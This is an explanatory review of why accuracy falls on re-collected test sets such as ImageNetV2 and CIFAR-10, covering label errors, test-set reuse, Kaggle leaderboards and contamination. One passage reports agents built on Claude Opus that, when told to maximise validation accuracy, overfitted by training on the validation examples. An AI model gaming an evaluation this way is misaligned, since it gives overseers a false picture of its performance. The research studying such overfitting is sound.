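Volkov and colleagues found objects from eight ImageNet categories, including a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, in a photograph that ImageNet labels only as "computer mouse". Only that label counts as correct under standard scoring, so a classifier that answers "desk" gets the image wrong. If the new test set contains more photographs like this than the original, accuracy will fall even if models recognise objects equally well in both.

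*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* tested this idea on 315 models. Their accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2 under the standard score, but by 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct. With the second method, 78 of the models lost less than one point.

The study used two existing sets of corrected labels, in which 16% of the old images and 48% of the new ones have more than one valid label. But different teams produced the two sets under different rules, and accepting more labels per image makes a test easier. Accepting more labels for the new images would shrink the accuracy gap even if they showed no more objects than the old ones.

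There is good evidence that the rules matter this much. Estimates for the same 50,000 old images range from 11.0% in an earlier relabelling to 33.3% in ReImageNet, the new set of labels by Volkov and colleagues. Their annotators first marked every object they could find, but the count depended on how hard each person looked for tiny things in the background, so they later marked only objects that a viewer notices immediately.

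A fairer comparison uses one team for both test sets. Shankar and colleagues did this in 2020 with 1,000 images from each, and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption* reports their results as 30.0% for the old images and 34.4% for the new ones. The 4.4-point difference is just above the margin of error of about 4.1 points for samples of this size, and far smaller than the 32-point difference between 16% and 48%.

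If 4.4 points is about right, the extra photographs with several labels cannot explain most of the drop by themselves. Even a model that missed all of them would lose only 4.4 points, and real models often give the expected label. The effect could be larger if the labelled object tends to be less prominent in the new photographs, which we cannot tell by counting labels.

The two sets of corrected labels also cover different shares of the images. The comparison leaves out about 6% of the old images, for which the annotators accepted no label, but only about 1% of the new ones. This difference probably works in the opposite direction, since it removes a greater number of troublesome images from the old set than from the new one.

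Most of the 315 models still lost at least a point on the new images when any valid label counted, which does not support the study's conclusion that models do equally well or better on them on average. The study also reports a smaller gap of 0 to 6 points on a score for naming all the valid labels, but that score is hard to interpret. The printed formula also gives credit for every absent category a model leaves out, so on artificial images with up to nine objects, a model that named none of them would score more than 98%. Yet the highest score reported on those images is 74.5%.

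### Wrong labels

Some labels are wrong under any reasonable reading. ReImageNet includes a photograph labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, and 3.8% of the images to contain nothing from any ImageNet category.

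These judgements come from seven annotators who used suggestions from models and were not experts on most of the categories. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that ReImageNet and ReaL, another relabelling of the same images, agree on only 86% of them about whether the original label is right.

Wrong labels can explain a drop only if the new test set has more of them than the old one, or if they lower accuracy more there. Volkov and colleagues roughly estimate the number of wrong labels in ImageNetV2 using two strong models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g. They looked only at images for which both models gave the same answer. On the old images, that answer differed from the corrected labels 4.74% of the time. On ImageNetV2, it differed from the published labels for 11.15% of 6,801 images. They attribute the difference of 6.41 points, or 436 images, to wrong labels in ImageNetV2 and treat it as a minimum.

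Volkov and colleagues scored the old images on corrected labels and the new ones on uncorrected labels, so the two percentages do not show that ImageNetV2 has more wrong labels than the old test set. The old set would also look worse on its uncorrected labels. The minimum of 436 is uncertain too. Any valid category counts as correct under the corrected labels, but only one does in ImageNetV2, so some of these images may be correctly labeled and have a second right answer. Others may be hard photographs on which both models made the same mistake.

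*Hard or Mislabeled?* puts the share of wrong labels in ImageNetV2 at 11.9%, based on people's relabelling of all 10,000 images. The share for the old test set is 11.1% according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The ReaL figure is probably the better comparison, because people relabelled ImageNetV2 by a similar procedure, accepting or rejecting categories that models had proposed. By that comparison, the new test set has a smaller share of wrong labels than the old one.

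Even if the two test sets have a similar number of wrong labels, those labels can lower measured accuracy more in one set than in the other. The same study reports the share of images that a standard ResNet-50 gets wrong in each set, and the share of those errors where the label is wrong. Multiplying the two gives the share of all images that count as errors and have a wrong label. The remaining errors are on correctly labeled images.

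| ResNet-50's errors, as a share of all images | Old images | ImageNetV2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is wrong | 6.5% | 10.0% | 3.5 |
| Label is valid | 17.0% | 26.8% | 9.8 |
| Total | 23.5% | 36.8% | 13.3 |

By this calculation, about a quarter of the network's drop in accuracy comes from images with wrong labels. The rest comes from images with a valid label, including those that show several objects. The split is approximate because it uses ReImageNet for the old images and a different relabelling for the new ones. In the relabelling of ImageNetV2, people judged categories proposed by models, so a label the models did not predict may have been more likely to count as wrong.

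Wrong labels lower accuracy less on the old images, possibly because models have learned some of the same mistakes from ImageNet's training set. If sidewinders are also labeled as horned vipers in the training set, a model is marked correct for repeating the error. The results of Volkov and colleagues imply that EVA-02, the most accurate model they tested, gave the original label for at least a third of the images where that label is wrong and another category is right. The workers who labeled the new images may have made different mistakes, which no model had a chance to learn.

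Images that every model misses are the least reliable evidence that a test set is harder. *Hard or Mislabeled?* tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. All 66 missed the same 3.8% of the old images and the same 7.3% of ImageNetV2 (726 photographs). Human relabelling found that 67% of those 726 and 61% of the corresponding old images had wrong labels. These mislabelled images make up about 4.8% of the new test set and 2.3% of the old one, so they account for about 2.5 points of each classifier's drop in accuracy. When two multimodal models judged the labels, they found errors in 53% of the 726, so the true difference may be smaller.

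Some of the new images are hard for models even though their labels are correct and complete. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified each of 2,061 new images, and the relabelling confirmed that 265 of these show only the category on their label. Another 36 classifiers, which had played no part in choosing these images, averaged 45% on the 265, compared with 72% on the whole of ImageNetV2.

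### Do people find the new images harder?

Selection frequency measures how readily people accept that a picture shows its category, so the second round of measurement suggests that the new ImageNet photographs are slightly less clear to people too. But the 4.5-point difference is weak evidence of how many mistakes people would make on the classifiers' task, because ticking pictures in a grid is easier than choosing one of 1,000 categories.

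In the CIFAR-10 experiment, nine graduate students classified both old and new images. Four did better on the old images and five on the new ones, and no student's two scores differed by more than five points. Each student's score on the new images has a margin of error of roughly eight points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also compared only the hardest images in each set. If the new test set contained more hard images, the students could do equally well on both samples and still do worse on the new set as a whole. Recht and colleagues looked at the new CIFAR-10 images that no model classified correctly, and found all of them valid and recognisable. This is a useful check for gross errors, but not an independent one, because they had chosen the images themselves.

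### The unexplained drop on CIFAR-10

Nobody matched CIFAR-10 images by selection frequency, so the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found cannot have affected them in that form. Wrong labels are also rare in the old CIFAR-10 test set. *Hard or Mislabeled?* compared the test set's labels with about 50 human votes per image, and the most common vote differed from the label for only 0.8% of images. We would need similar votes for the new images to rule out wrong labels there, but two researchers had checked each new image.

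Near-duplicates explain a little. The near copies in the old test set add only about 0.6 points to the score of a model with 93% accuracy, which loses 8 to 9 points on the new images. Weaker models can gain more from them. The weakest random-features model scored 83.3% on the old images. If it got all the near copies right, which make up 8% of the set, its accuracy a on the rest follows from

83.3 = 0.92 × a + 0.08 × 100

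which gives a = 81.8%. The near copies would then account for about 1.5 of the 15.4 points it lost.

Ships also make up only 8% of the new test set, compared with 10% of the original, because the researchers left out rare keywords, many of which belonged to the ship class. On another version with exactly 200 images per class, the weaker models scored about 0.3 points higher, but the best model's accuracy fell by the same amount as before.

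Recht and colleagues then trained networks to tell old test images from new ones. The best network, trained on 3,200 images, correctly classified 53.1% of 800 others, which is not clearly better than guessing. Any difference between the two sets must be too subtle for these networks to learn from so few examples, yet it more than doubled the error rate of a ResNet-110. The cause of most of the CIFAR-10 drop remains unknown.

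### Why the explanations cannot be added up

The proposed causes of the accuracy drop on ImageNet partly overlap, because they can involve the same photographs. If a picture labelled "pier" shows a bridge, few workers will tick it, so its selection frequency will be low. The same can happen when the labelled object is a small item on a crowded desk. Noisy matching would let more pictures of both kinds into the new test set, where models would lose accuracy because some labels are wrong and some pictures contain other objects.

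Engstrom and colleagues' adjustment for selection frequency gives such photographs less weight, so the 8.1 points it explains already include some of the loss that other studies attribute to labels. Adding the 3.5 points calculated for ResNet-50 would therefore count many of the same images twice, even though the sum nearly equals the average drop of 11.7 points.

The effect of images having several valid labels is also hard to separate from the effect of wrong labels. A score based on corrected labels accepts labels for a second object in the image, but it also fixes mistaken labels, so a smaller gap on that score could be due to either change. To separate the causes, one team would have to relabel all the old and new images under the same rules, then compare models on photographs with one correct label and the same true selection frequency.

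Tuning on the old test images can explain at most the part of the accuracy drop that other causes do not. Engstrom and colleagues estimate this part at 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. It could be larger if the new photographs are easier than the old ones in some way that selection frequency does not capture.

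## Has reusing the same test set inflated scores, and what limits the damage?

The fitted slopes above one are not evidence that overfitting grows as models improve, but tuning to the test set could still account for the few points of the ImageNet drop that remain unexplained. In theory, years of testing on the same images can inflate scores by much more than that. Competitions that keep part of their test data hidden provide better evidence of what happens in practice.

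### Models fixed in advance

Suppose someone finishes k models and only then tests them on n images. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n independent results is likely to stray from its true value. For a single model, the probability that the test accuracy misses the population accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The union bound adds up this probability over all the models:

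P(any of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

For 1,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, ln(40,000) is about 10.6 and ε is 0.0103. So with 95% confidence, all 1,000 scores are within about 1.03 percentage points of their models' population accuracies. The same formula gives these margins for other cases, in percentage points.

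| Test examples | 1 model | 1,000 models | 1,000,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 23.0 | 29.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Increasing the number of models from 1,000 to a million widens the margin by less than a third, but a test set of 100 examples is too small even for one model. The true margins are somewhat narrower, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any accuracy.

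### Models that depend on earlier scores

The calculation assumes that the models were chosen independently of the test images. A researcher who looks at one score before designing the next model breaks that assumption. On n images a score can take n + 1 values, and the researcher might react differently to each. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the last of k models could then be any of (n + 1)^(k − 1) possible models. A guarantee has to cover all of them. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, using this number in the union bound widens the margin from 1 point to 33.

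Such a wide margin only means that the theory can't exclude large inflation. Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* that someone who knows nothing about the task can actually produce it. Their attack applies to a test with two possible labels and works as follows:

1. Submit many lists of random labels and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each test example, take the label that most of the kept lists chose.
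4. Submit the result.

For example, with 1,000 random lists and 4,000 test examples, a list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points. The half that score above 50% average about 50.6%, so each of them is slightly more likely than not to have the right label for any given test example. A majority vote of these 500 lists scores about 61%, while the best single list of the 1,000 would score only about 52.6%. On any other examples, the majority vote is still right half the time.

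Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, but that is enough that the guarantee no longer holds. With k submissions and n test examples, the score inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), whereas the margin of error for models fixed in advance grows only with √(log(k)/n).

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalised this problem in 2015. The field that studies it is called adaptive data analysis. Their remedy, as Mania and colleagues describe it, is to add random noise to the scores before releasing them. In the worst case this permits quadratically more tests, so if exact scores are safe for about 100 tests, noisy ones are safe for about 10,000. Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions about a test set of n examples.

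### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides the hidden second test set that ImageNet lacks. Participants submit predictions for a whole test set without knowing its labels. Kaggle immediately posts the score on one part to a public leaderboard. The score on the other part stays private until after the deadline and determines the winners. If the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so any difference between public and private scores comes from overfitting or chance.

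Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) used this design in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They analysed 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and looked most closely at the 34 that Kaggle had scored by accuracy. For each of these, they plotted private accuracy against public accuracy. If overfitting were widespread, private accuracy would level off as public accuracy rose. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the fitted line was close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal.

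The submissions with the highest public scores have had the most opportunity to overfit, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% separately. These are the results for the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions.

| Competition | Submissions | Public test examples | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | Public and private scores agree |
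| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | Public scores about 1 point too high |
| Spoken commands | 24,263 | 3,171 | Public scores about 1 point too low |
| Product photographs | 5,859 | 530,455 | Public and private scores agree |

Overfitting can't make public scores too low, so the result for spoken commands must have another cause. It could well be chance, since there were only 3,171 public examples. Slight overfitting could explain the insurance result.

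In a more sensitive test, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. In most of these four competitions, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern that overfitting would produce. However, the calculation treats submissions as independent, even though many teams use the same software. With hundreds of thousands of test examples, it also detects differences too small to matter. Roelofs and colleagues estimate that the possible effect on accuracy is typically less than one percentage point.

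Three competitions did not fit the pattern. In one, on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The third had 90 public examples.

The Kaggle results are the best evidence that ordinary tuning does little damage, but they don't apply fully to ImageNet. A Kaggle competition is far shorter than the decade researchers spent on ImageNet. Its participants also know that the hidden scores decide the prize, so they have a reason not to trust the public ones. Researchers who tested on ImageNet's validation images had no such reason, because nobody was going to check their results on a hidden set.

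More recent Kaggle data look similar on average. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), which covers competitions up to June 2025, found that a participant's public and private scores typically differed by 5% to 10% of the range of public scores. This figure doesn't measure the amount of overfitting, because it counts differences in both directions and would be positive by chance alone. A few terrible submissions also make it smaller by widening the range.

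The exceptions are more informative. In a contest to predict Walmart's sales, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, because sales had risen every June and the adjustment improved their public scores. The private part of the test set covered a later period, when sales did not rise as usual. Some of the public top 100 fell far down the ranking, while teams that had not made this adjustment gained 1,000 to 5,000 places. Tuning and a distribution shift both contributed, and a random split of the test set would have hidden the problem. A contest on brain tumours had only about 310 samples, and the scores were hardly distinguishable from guessing.

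### Small gains that vanish

Even when a ranking is stable overall, teams near the top can waste a lot of effort. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, with almost 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. Its score, plotted against one of those settings, has a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data.

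In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, Kooklan (2026) measured this effect for his own competition entry. The task was to measure muscle thickness and the angle and length of muscle fibres in ultrasound images. Entries were scored by their error on 103 public and 206 private images, so lower scores were better. After the deadline, Kooklan took 65 pairs of submissions that differed in a single change and checked whether the change had the same effect on the public and private scores.

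| Size of the effect on the public score | Changes | Same direction on the private score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or more | 29 | 23 |
| 0.003 to 0.01 | 15 | 10 |
| Less than 0.003 | 21 | 12 |

Large improvements on the public images usually carried over to the private ones. The biggest came from correcting the proportions of images that the scanners had stored stretched or squashed, which improved the public score by 0.029 and the private score by 0.037. Of 20 small corrections he made near the end, only nine moved the private score in the same direction as the public score, about as many as expected by chance. The ones he kept improved his public score by 0.0092 but made his private score worse by 0.0003.

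Kooklan had also prepared a simpler entry to guard against overfitting, with one correction for length and one for thickness. But he had chosen both corrections using the same public images, and this entry did worse on the private images than the more elaborate version. He estimates that an effect measured on the public images had to be about 0.011 to 0.017 to be distinguishable from noise. Most of his late corrections had effects of 0.002 to 0.004.

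His late tuning made the public score misleading, but the model was about as good on new images as before. If many teams worked this way, benchmark scores would overstate progress, but the models wouldn't get worse.

### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by selecting models on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They used five benchmarks and eight types of network for each. In every run, they split the data at random into training, validation and test sets and trained a model with each of 30 random hyperparameter combinations. They then chose one model by its validation accuracy and one by its test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. With 30 runs per network on each benchmark, they trained 36,000 models.

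The second model is by definition the best of the 30 on the test set, so it can never score lower than the first, and only the size of the gap matters. The table gives the range of this gap across the eight networks for three of the benchmarks. MNIST-1D is a small artificial variant of MNIST, and MRPC is the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Benchmark | Average gain from tuning on the test set, in points | Standard deviation between runs, in points | Runs with no gain |
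|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 41% |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 13% |

The gain was statistically detectable for every network on every benchmark. Detecting it took about three combinations on MNIST-1D and MRPC, and about 13 on CIFAR-10. In 20 of the 24 cases behind this table, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Often there was no gain, nearly always because the same combination came first on both the validation and test sets.

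The rankings hardly changed. The eight networks stayed in the same order on three of the five benchmarks, and on the other two a single adjacent pair swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on Recht and colleagues' re-collected images. The models tuned on the test set did no better than the others on these images, apart from noise, so their earlier advantage was not real.

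The gain from tuning on the test set is less harmless than it looks when compared with the variation between runs. Random variation helps some networks, hurts others and averages out over many runs, while this gain always raises scores. If everyone tunes this way, all scores rise by similar amounts and the ranking stays the same, but it may change if only some do. On MRPC, the best network reached 86.2% and the runner-up 86.0% when both were tuned on the validation set. The runner-up reached 87.1% when tuned on the test set, so it would have taken first place if it alone had been tuned that way. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge this unfairness and ask researchers to report when they tune on test data.

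Their experiment also covers only one search at a time. The 30 combinations were random, so no choice depended on an earlier score until the final selection. Researchers adjust each attempt based on the last result, and thousands have done so on CIFAR-10, building on one another's published work. Together, their work could inflate scores more than a single search does. But the gain from a single search, less than 0.2 points, is much smaller than the 8.3 points that ResNet-110 lost on the re-collected images.

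### Reacting only to clear improvements

Researchers have proposed several reasons why real tuning does much less damage than the random-label attack. One comes from the Ladder, a leaderboard that Blum and Hardt designed to resist that attack. It publishes a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is half a point and the team's best is 76.0%, the Ladder reports 76.0% for a submission that gets 76.3% right and 76.5% for one that gets 76.6% right.

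With this margin a team can improve at most about 200 times, however often it submits. The team learns only which submissions were improvements and what those scored. Far fewer such records are possible than sequences of exact scores, so the union bound becomes useful again. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the best published score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), a bound that grows very slowly with the number of submissions k. When they simulated the random-label attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance, while a leaderboard with exact scores was badly wrong.

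The Ladder also has little effect on rankings in normal use. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own margin to score 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's.

They suggest that this may explain why overfitting is often mild even without such a leaderboard. Researchers who use the scores only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. This is plausible for large steps, such as a new type of network, but less convincing for the many small gains that researchers publish. Cutout's 0.12-point gain on CIFAR-10 would have fallen well short of a half-point margin, although it turned out to be real on the new images.

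### Models that make the same mistakes

The random lists in the attack are unrelated, so each matches different test labels by chance, and the attacker can combine those matches. Real models are much more alike. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were either both right or both wrong on 85% of images. For models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

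When models make similar mistakes, chance raises or lowers their test scores mostly together, so choosing the model with the best score causes less overfitting. If two models are equally accurate over the whole distribution, their test scores can differ only because of images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share d of all images, the difference between the scores on n test images has a standard deviation of about √(d/n). With 50,000 test images, this is 0.17 percentage points for d = 15% and 0.28 points for d = 38%.

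Mania and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for models fixed in advance. They assumed an accuracy of 75.6%, the average of the 66 models, and calculated how many models one could test on 50,000 images with every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. An exact version of the union bound allows about 257,000 models. Taking the similarity between models into account allows about four times as many. The number rises to about 100 million if some images are easy for every model and the models make independent mistakes on the rest. They note that this last assumption is not exactly true of real models, which also agree on the harder images.

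Models from automated searches on CIFAR-10 were even more similar. One such search is adaptive because it bases new network designs on how earlier ones performed. Its 20 best designs agreed on 97.6% of images.

Model similarity is the proposed explanation with the most direct measurements behind it, but its strong numerical results apply only to models chosen in advance. For adaptive choices, the theorem requires similarity among all the models a researcher might have built in response to any possible scores, and nobody can observe those. Similarity also can't remove chance errors that all models share, such as higher scores on a test set that happens to be slightly easy.

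### Many possible labels

Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2019 that tests with many classes are harder to overfit. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes the 2019 work as giving mathematical limits and attacks that depend on the number of classes.

Random guessing shows why a test set with more labels is harder to overfit. On a test with two labels and 50,000 examples, the scores of random lists of answers have a standard deviation of 0.22 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, a random list is right 0.1% of the time and the standard deviation is only 0.014 points, so picking the best of many random lists raises the score much less. Learning that an answer is wrong also reveals less, because it leaves 999 possible labels instead of one.

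ImageNet's many classes protect it well against someone who starts without a model. But a researcher starts from a good model, which has already narrowed most photographs to a few categories, so the protection is closer to that of a test with few labels. A test set can also last without many classes. Bertran and colleagues found no overfitting from ordinary use even on a task with two labels, classifying the opinion in a text as positive or negative. That task had 20,000 validation examples, which may have mattered more than the number of labels.

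### Strategies that fit into a few words

The union bound counts the models that could have resulted from the tuning. Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed in 2021 to count descriptions instead. As Bertran and colleagues explain it, one imagines a referee who knows the field well but has learned nothing from results on the test set. If a researcher can tell the referee how to rebuild the model in a short message, the model can't contain much information about the particular test images. There are only so many short messages. If M is the number of possible ones, then with 95% confidence the models they describe all have scores within

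√( ln(40M) / 2n )

of their population accuracy. This is the formula for models fixed in advance, with M in place of k. It no longer matters how many models the researcher tried along the way.

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea with AI agents, which have an advantage over human researchers because a fresh agent remembers nothing. All of their agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus. An "explorer" agent worked on a task for up to several hundred rounds. In each round, it wrote training code, trained a model, received its score on a validation set and decided what to try next. The validation set thus served as a heavily reused benchmark. The researchers also kept a holdout set that no agent saw.

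Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, another agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The summaries described choices such as the number of layers and the training method in dense shorthand. A fresh "reproducer" agent then had to rebuild the model from only the summary and the training data.

The eight tasks included CIFAR-10, ImageNet and training a small language model. The explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close on all of them, so there was no visible overfitting. Reproducers given a 32-token summary matched the explorer in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the summary left out important details. Reproducers given no summary did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did carry information. For the language model, a 16-token summary was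 enough, but an 8-token summary gave clearly worse results.

The experiment's standard for a match was loose. The reproducer could fall short by up to 5% of the explorer's result (4.5 points for an accuracy of 90%), so an explorer that had gained a point or two by overfitting could still have passed. The mathematical guarantee is also weak. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a string of 32 tokens, the formula gives a margin of about 6 points with 50,000 validation examples and almost 20 points with 5,000. Bertran and colleagues explain that the formula treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although only a few are sensible instructions.

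### Feedback of a single bit

In a second experiment, the explorers saw only whether each new model had beaten the best so far on the validation set, not its score. This one-bit feedback is a stricter version of the Ladder. These explorers did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks.

This supports Blum and Hardt's suggestion that a score is useful mostly for showing whether a model is an improvement. It also gives a much tighter guarantee. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and at most seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can be arranged among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. On 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 4.7 points. With exact scores, the number of possible histories has more than 180 digits, and the margin would be about 20 points.

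For the five classification tasks, a sharper formula reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points. The guarantee covers the explorer's own model in these runs, but not in the runs with the short summaries.

### Gains that could not be passed on

If short descriptions explain why ordinary tuning does little harm, gains from real overfitting should have no short description. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy above all else. For some tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to it, which rewards memorisation.

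The explorers overfitted heavily, often by training on the validation examples. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers then received summaries of up to 128 tokens, four times as long as the shorter ones in the first experiment. They failed to match the explorer in all 38 cases, and their results followed the holdout scores instead. They failed in only six of the other 64 cases.

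The result fits the theory, but this was an easy case. An agent that has trained on the validation examples can't pass on its gain to an agent that doesn't have them, however long the message is. On ImageNet, people worry about a subtler kind of overfitting, which comes from many small choices that each helped a little on the familiar images. The experiment didn't produce that kind, so we don't know whether short summaries would expose it.

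Arora and Zhang's referee must also know nothing that came from the test set, but a language model has been trained on text about years of research on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including which methods scored best on them. When a summary names a well-known method, the reproducer fills in details that researchers may have chosen using the same test images, so the summary's length doesn't account for that earlier tuning. Bertran and colleagues address the related risk that the model has memorised validation data, a form of contamination. They point out that the explorers needed many rounds to improve and that very short summaries failed, but say that only newly collected data would settle the question.

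The experiment therefore shows that one project's tuning adds little information about the test set, but it can't show how much of this information the whole field has accumulated over ten years.

### When to expect serious overfitting

All these protections weaken when the test set is small. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* by defeating the Ladder. They created 120 artificial examples, each with 1,000 measurements and an outcome to predict, and shuffled the outcomes so there was nothing to learn. They used about a third of the examples to compute the leaderboard scores.

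Their attack tries each measurement in turn and keeps the last one for which the Ladder reports an improvement. It then tries adding each of the others and repeats the process. After ten rounds, the prediction error on the leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4. On new data, the model should have an error of about 1, the same as a useless model. The attack takes almost 10,000 submissions, so a limit on submissions would have stopped it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues instead propose adding some randomness to the scores that the Ladder publishes.

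Real competitions also score many submissions on small test sets. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition for AI systems on abstract puzzles, had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even for 10,000 systems fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a margin of error of 25 points on 100 tasks. The real error is probably smaller, because many of the systems must have been similar, but keeping the tasks secret does not prevent this error.

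Overfitting is also hard to detect with a small hidden test set. *MS MARCO* (2021) examines a search engine leaderboard with 5,793 public queries. On 45 private queries, the leading system's expected rank was only third or fourth, depending on the measure. Overfitting might explain this, but with so few queries even the truly best system would often lose first place by chance.

Direct access to the test examples is the most serious risk, because a model can then memorise the answers. Bertran and colleagues' agents needed no special skill to do this once they had the data and an instruction to win. ImageNet's validation labels are public, so that benchmark relies on the convention of not training on them.

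In other respects, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are hard to overfit, because their test sets are large and the models people test on them are very similar. In Kaggle competitions with large, randomly split test sets, tuning to the test set rarely seems to have inflated scores by more than about a point. After Engstrom and colleagues' adjustment, 3.6 points of the ImageNet drop remain. If such tuning explained all of them, ImageNet would be an unusually bad case. Ten years of reuse might have caused that much overfitting, but undetected differences between the old and new photographs are at least as likely to explain the remaining drop.

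## Do language-model benchmark scores hold up on newly written questions?

The classifiers that researchers compare on ImageNet mostly learn from the same images, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no common training set. They learn to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and their developers seldom publish what those collections contain. If people have posted a benchmark's questions and answers online, a model may have trained on them. This is called contamination, and it can raise a score much more than ordinary tuning does.

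### Four reasons for a lower score

Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly but only 70% of a newly written set. The model may have memorised some of the old answers, part of the old score may come from adaptive overfitting, or the new questions may be harder.

Developers also train models on practice material in the same format as the test, such as multiple-choice questions. This also helps on new questions in that format, so the score falls only if the format changes. Each cause should therefore produce a different pattern of scores.

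| Cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Contamination | Only models trained after the old questions became public lose accuracy, and they can reproduce the old text |
| Adaptive overfitting | Models lose accuracy even if their training data did not include the old questions, and those that developers chose by their old scores lose the most |
| Harder new questions | People do worse too, and so do models trained before the old questions existed |
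| Training on the type of task | Models keep their scores on new questions in the same format, but their lead over other models shrinks when the format changes or when all models get the same practice |

A small gap between scores on old and new questions does not prove that a model's training data excluded the old ones. A model that has memorised all the old answers will score just as well on new questions if it can solve that kind of problem without having seen the answers.

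### New questions for SQuAD

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers had already replicated one language benchmark, SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016). It consists of Wikipedia passages with questions written by paid online workers, and the answer is always a piece of the passage. The usual score, F1, measures how many words a model's answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "11" and the model answers "11 kids", half of the model's words are right and it has found the whole reference, so the F1 is 67 out of 100.

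Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new test sets for SQuAD, each with about 8,000 to 10,000 questions. For one, they drew 48 unused articles from the 10,000 that SQuAD's creators had sampled, using the text from around SQuAD's publication in June 2016. For the others, they used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of household goods. They matched SQuAD's passage lengths and gave workers nearly the same instructions, interface and pay. On these sets, they tested more than 100 models that other researchers had submitted to SQuAD's leaderboard, and they answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

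| Source of the new passages | Average loss of the models (F1 points) | Loss of BERT-Large, a widely used model | Loss of the human readers | Slope of new scores against old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

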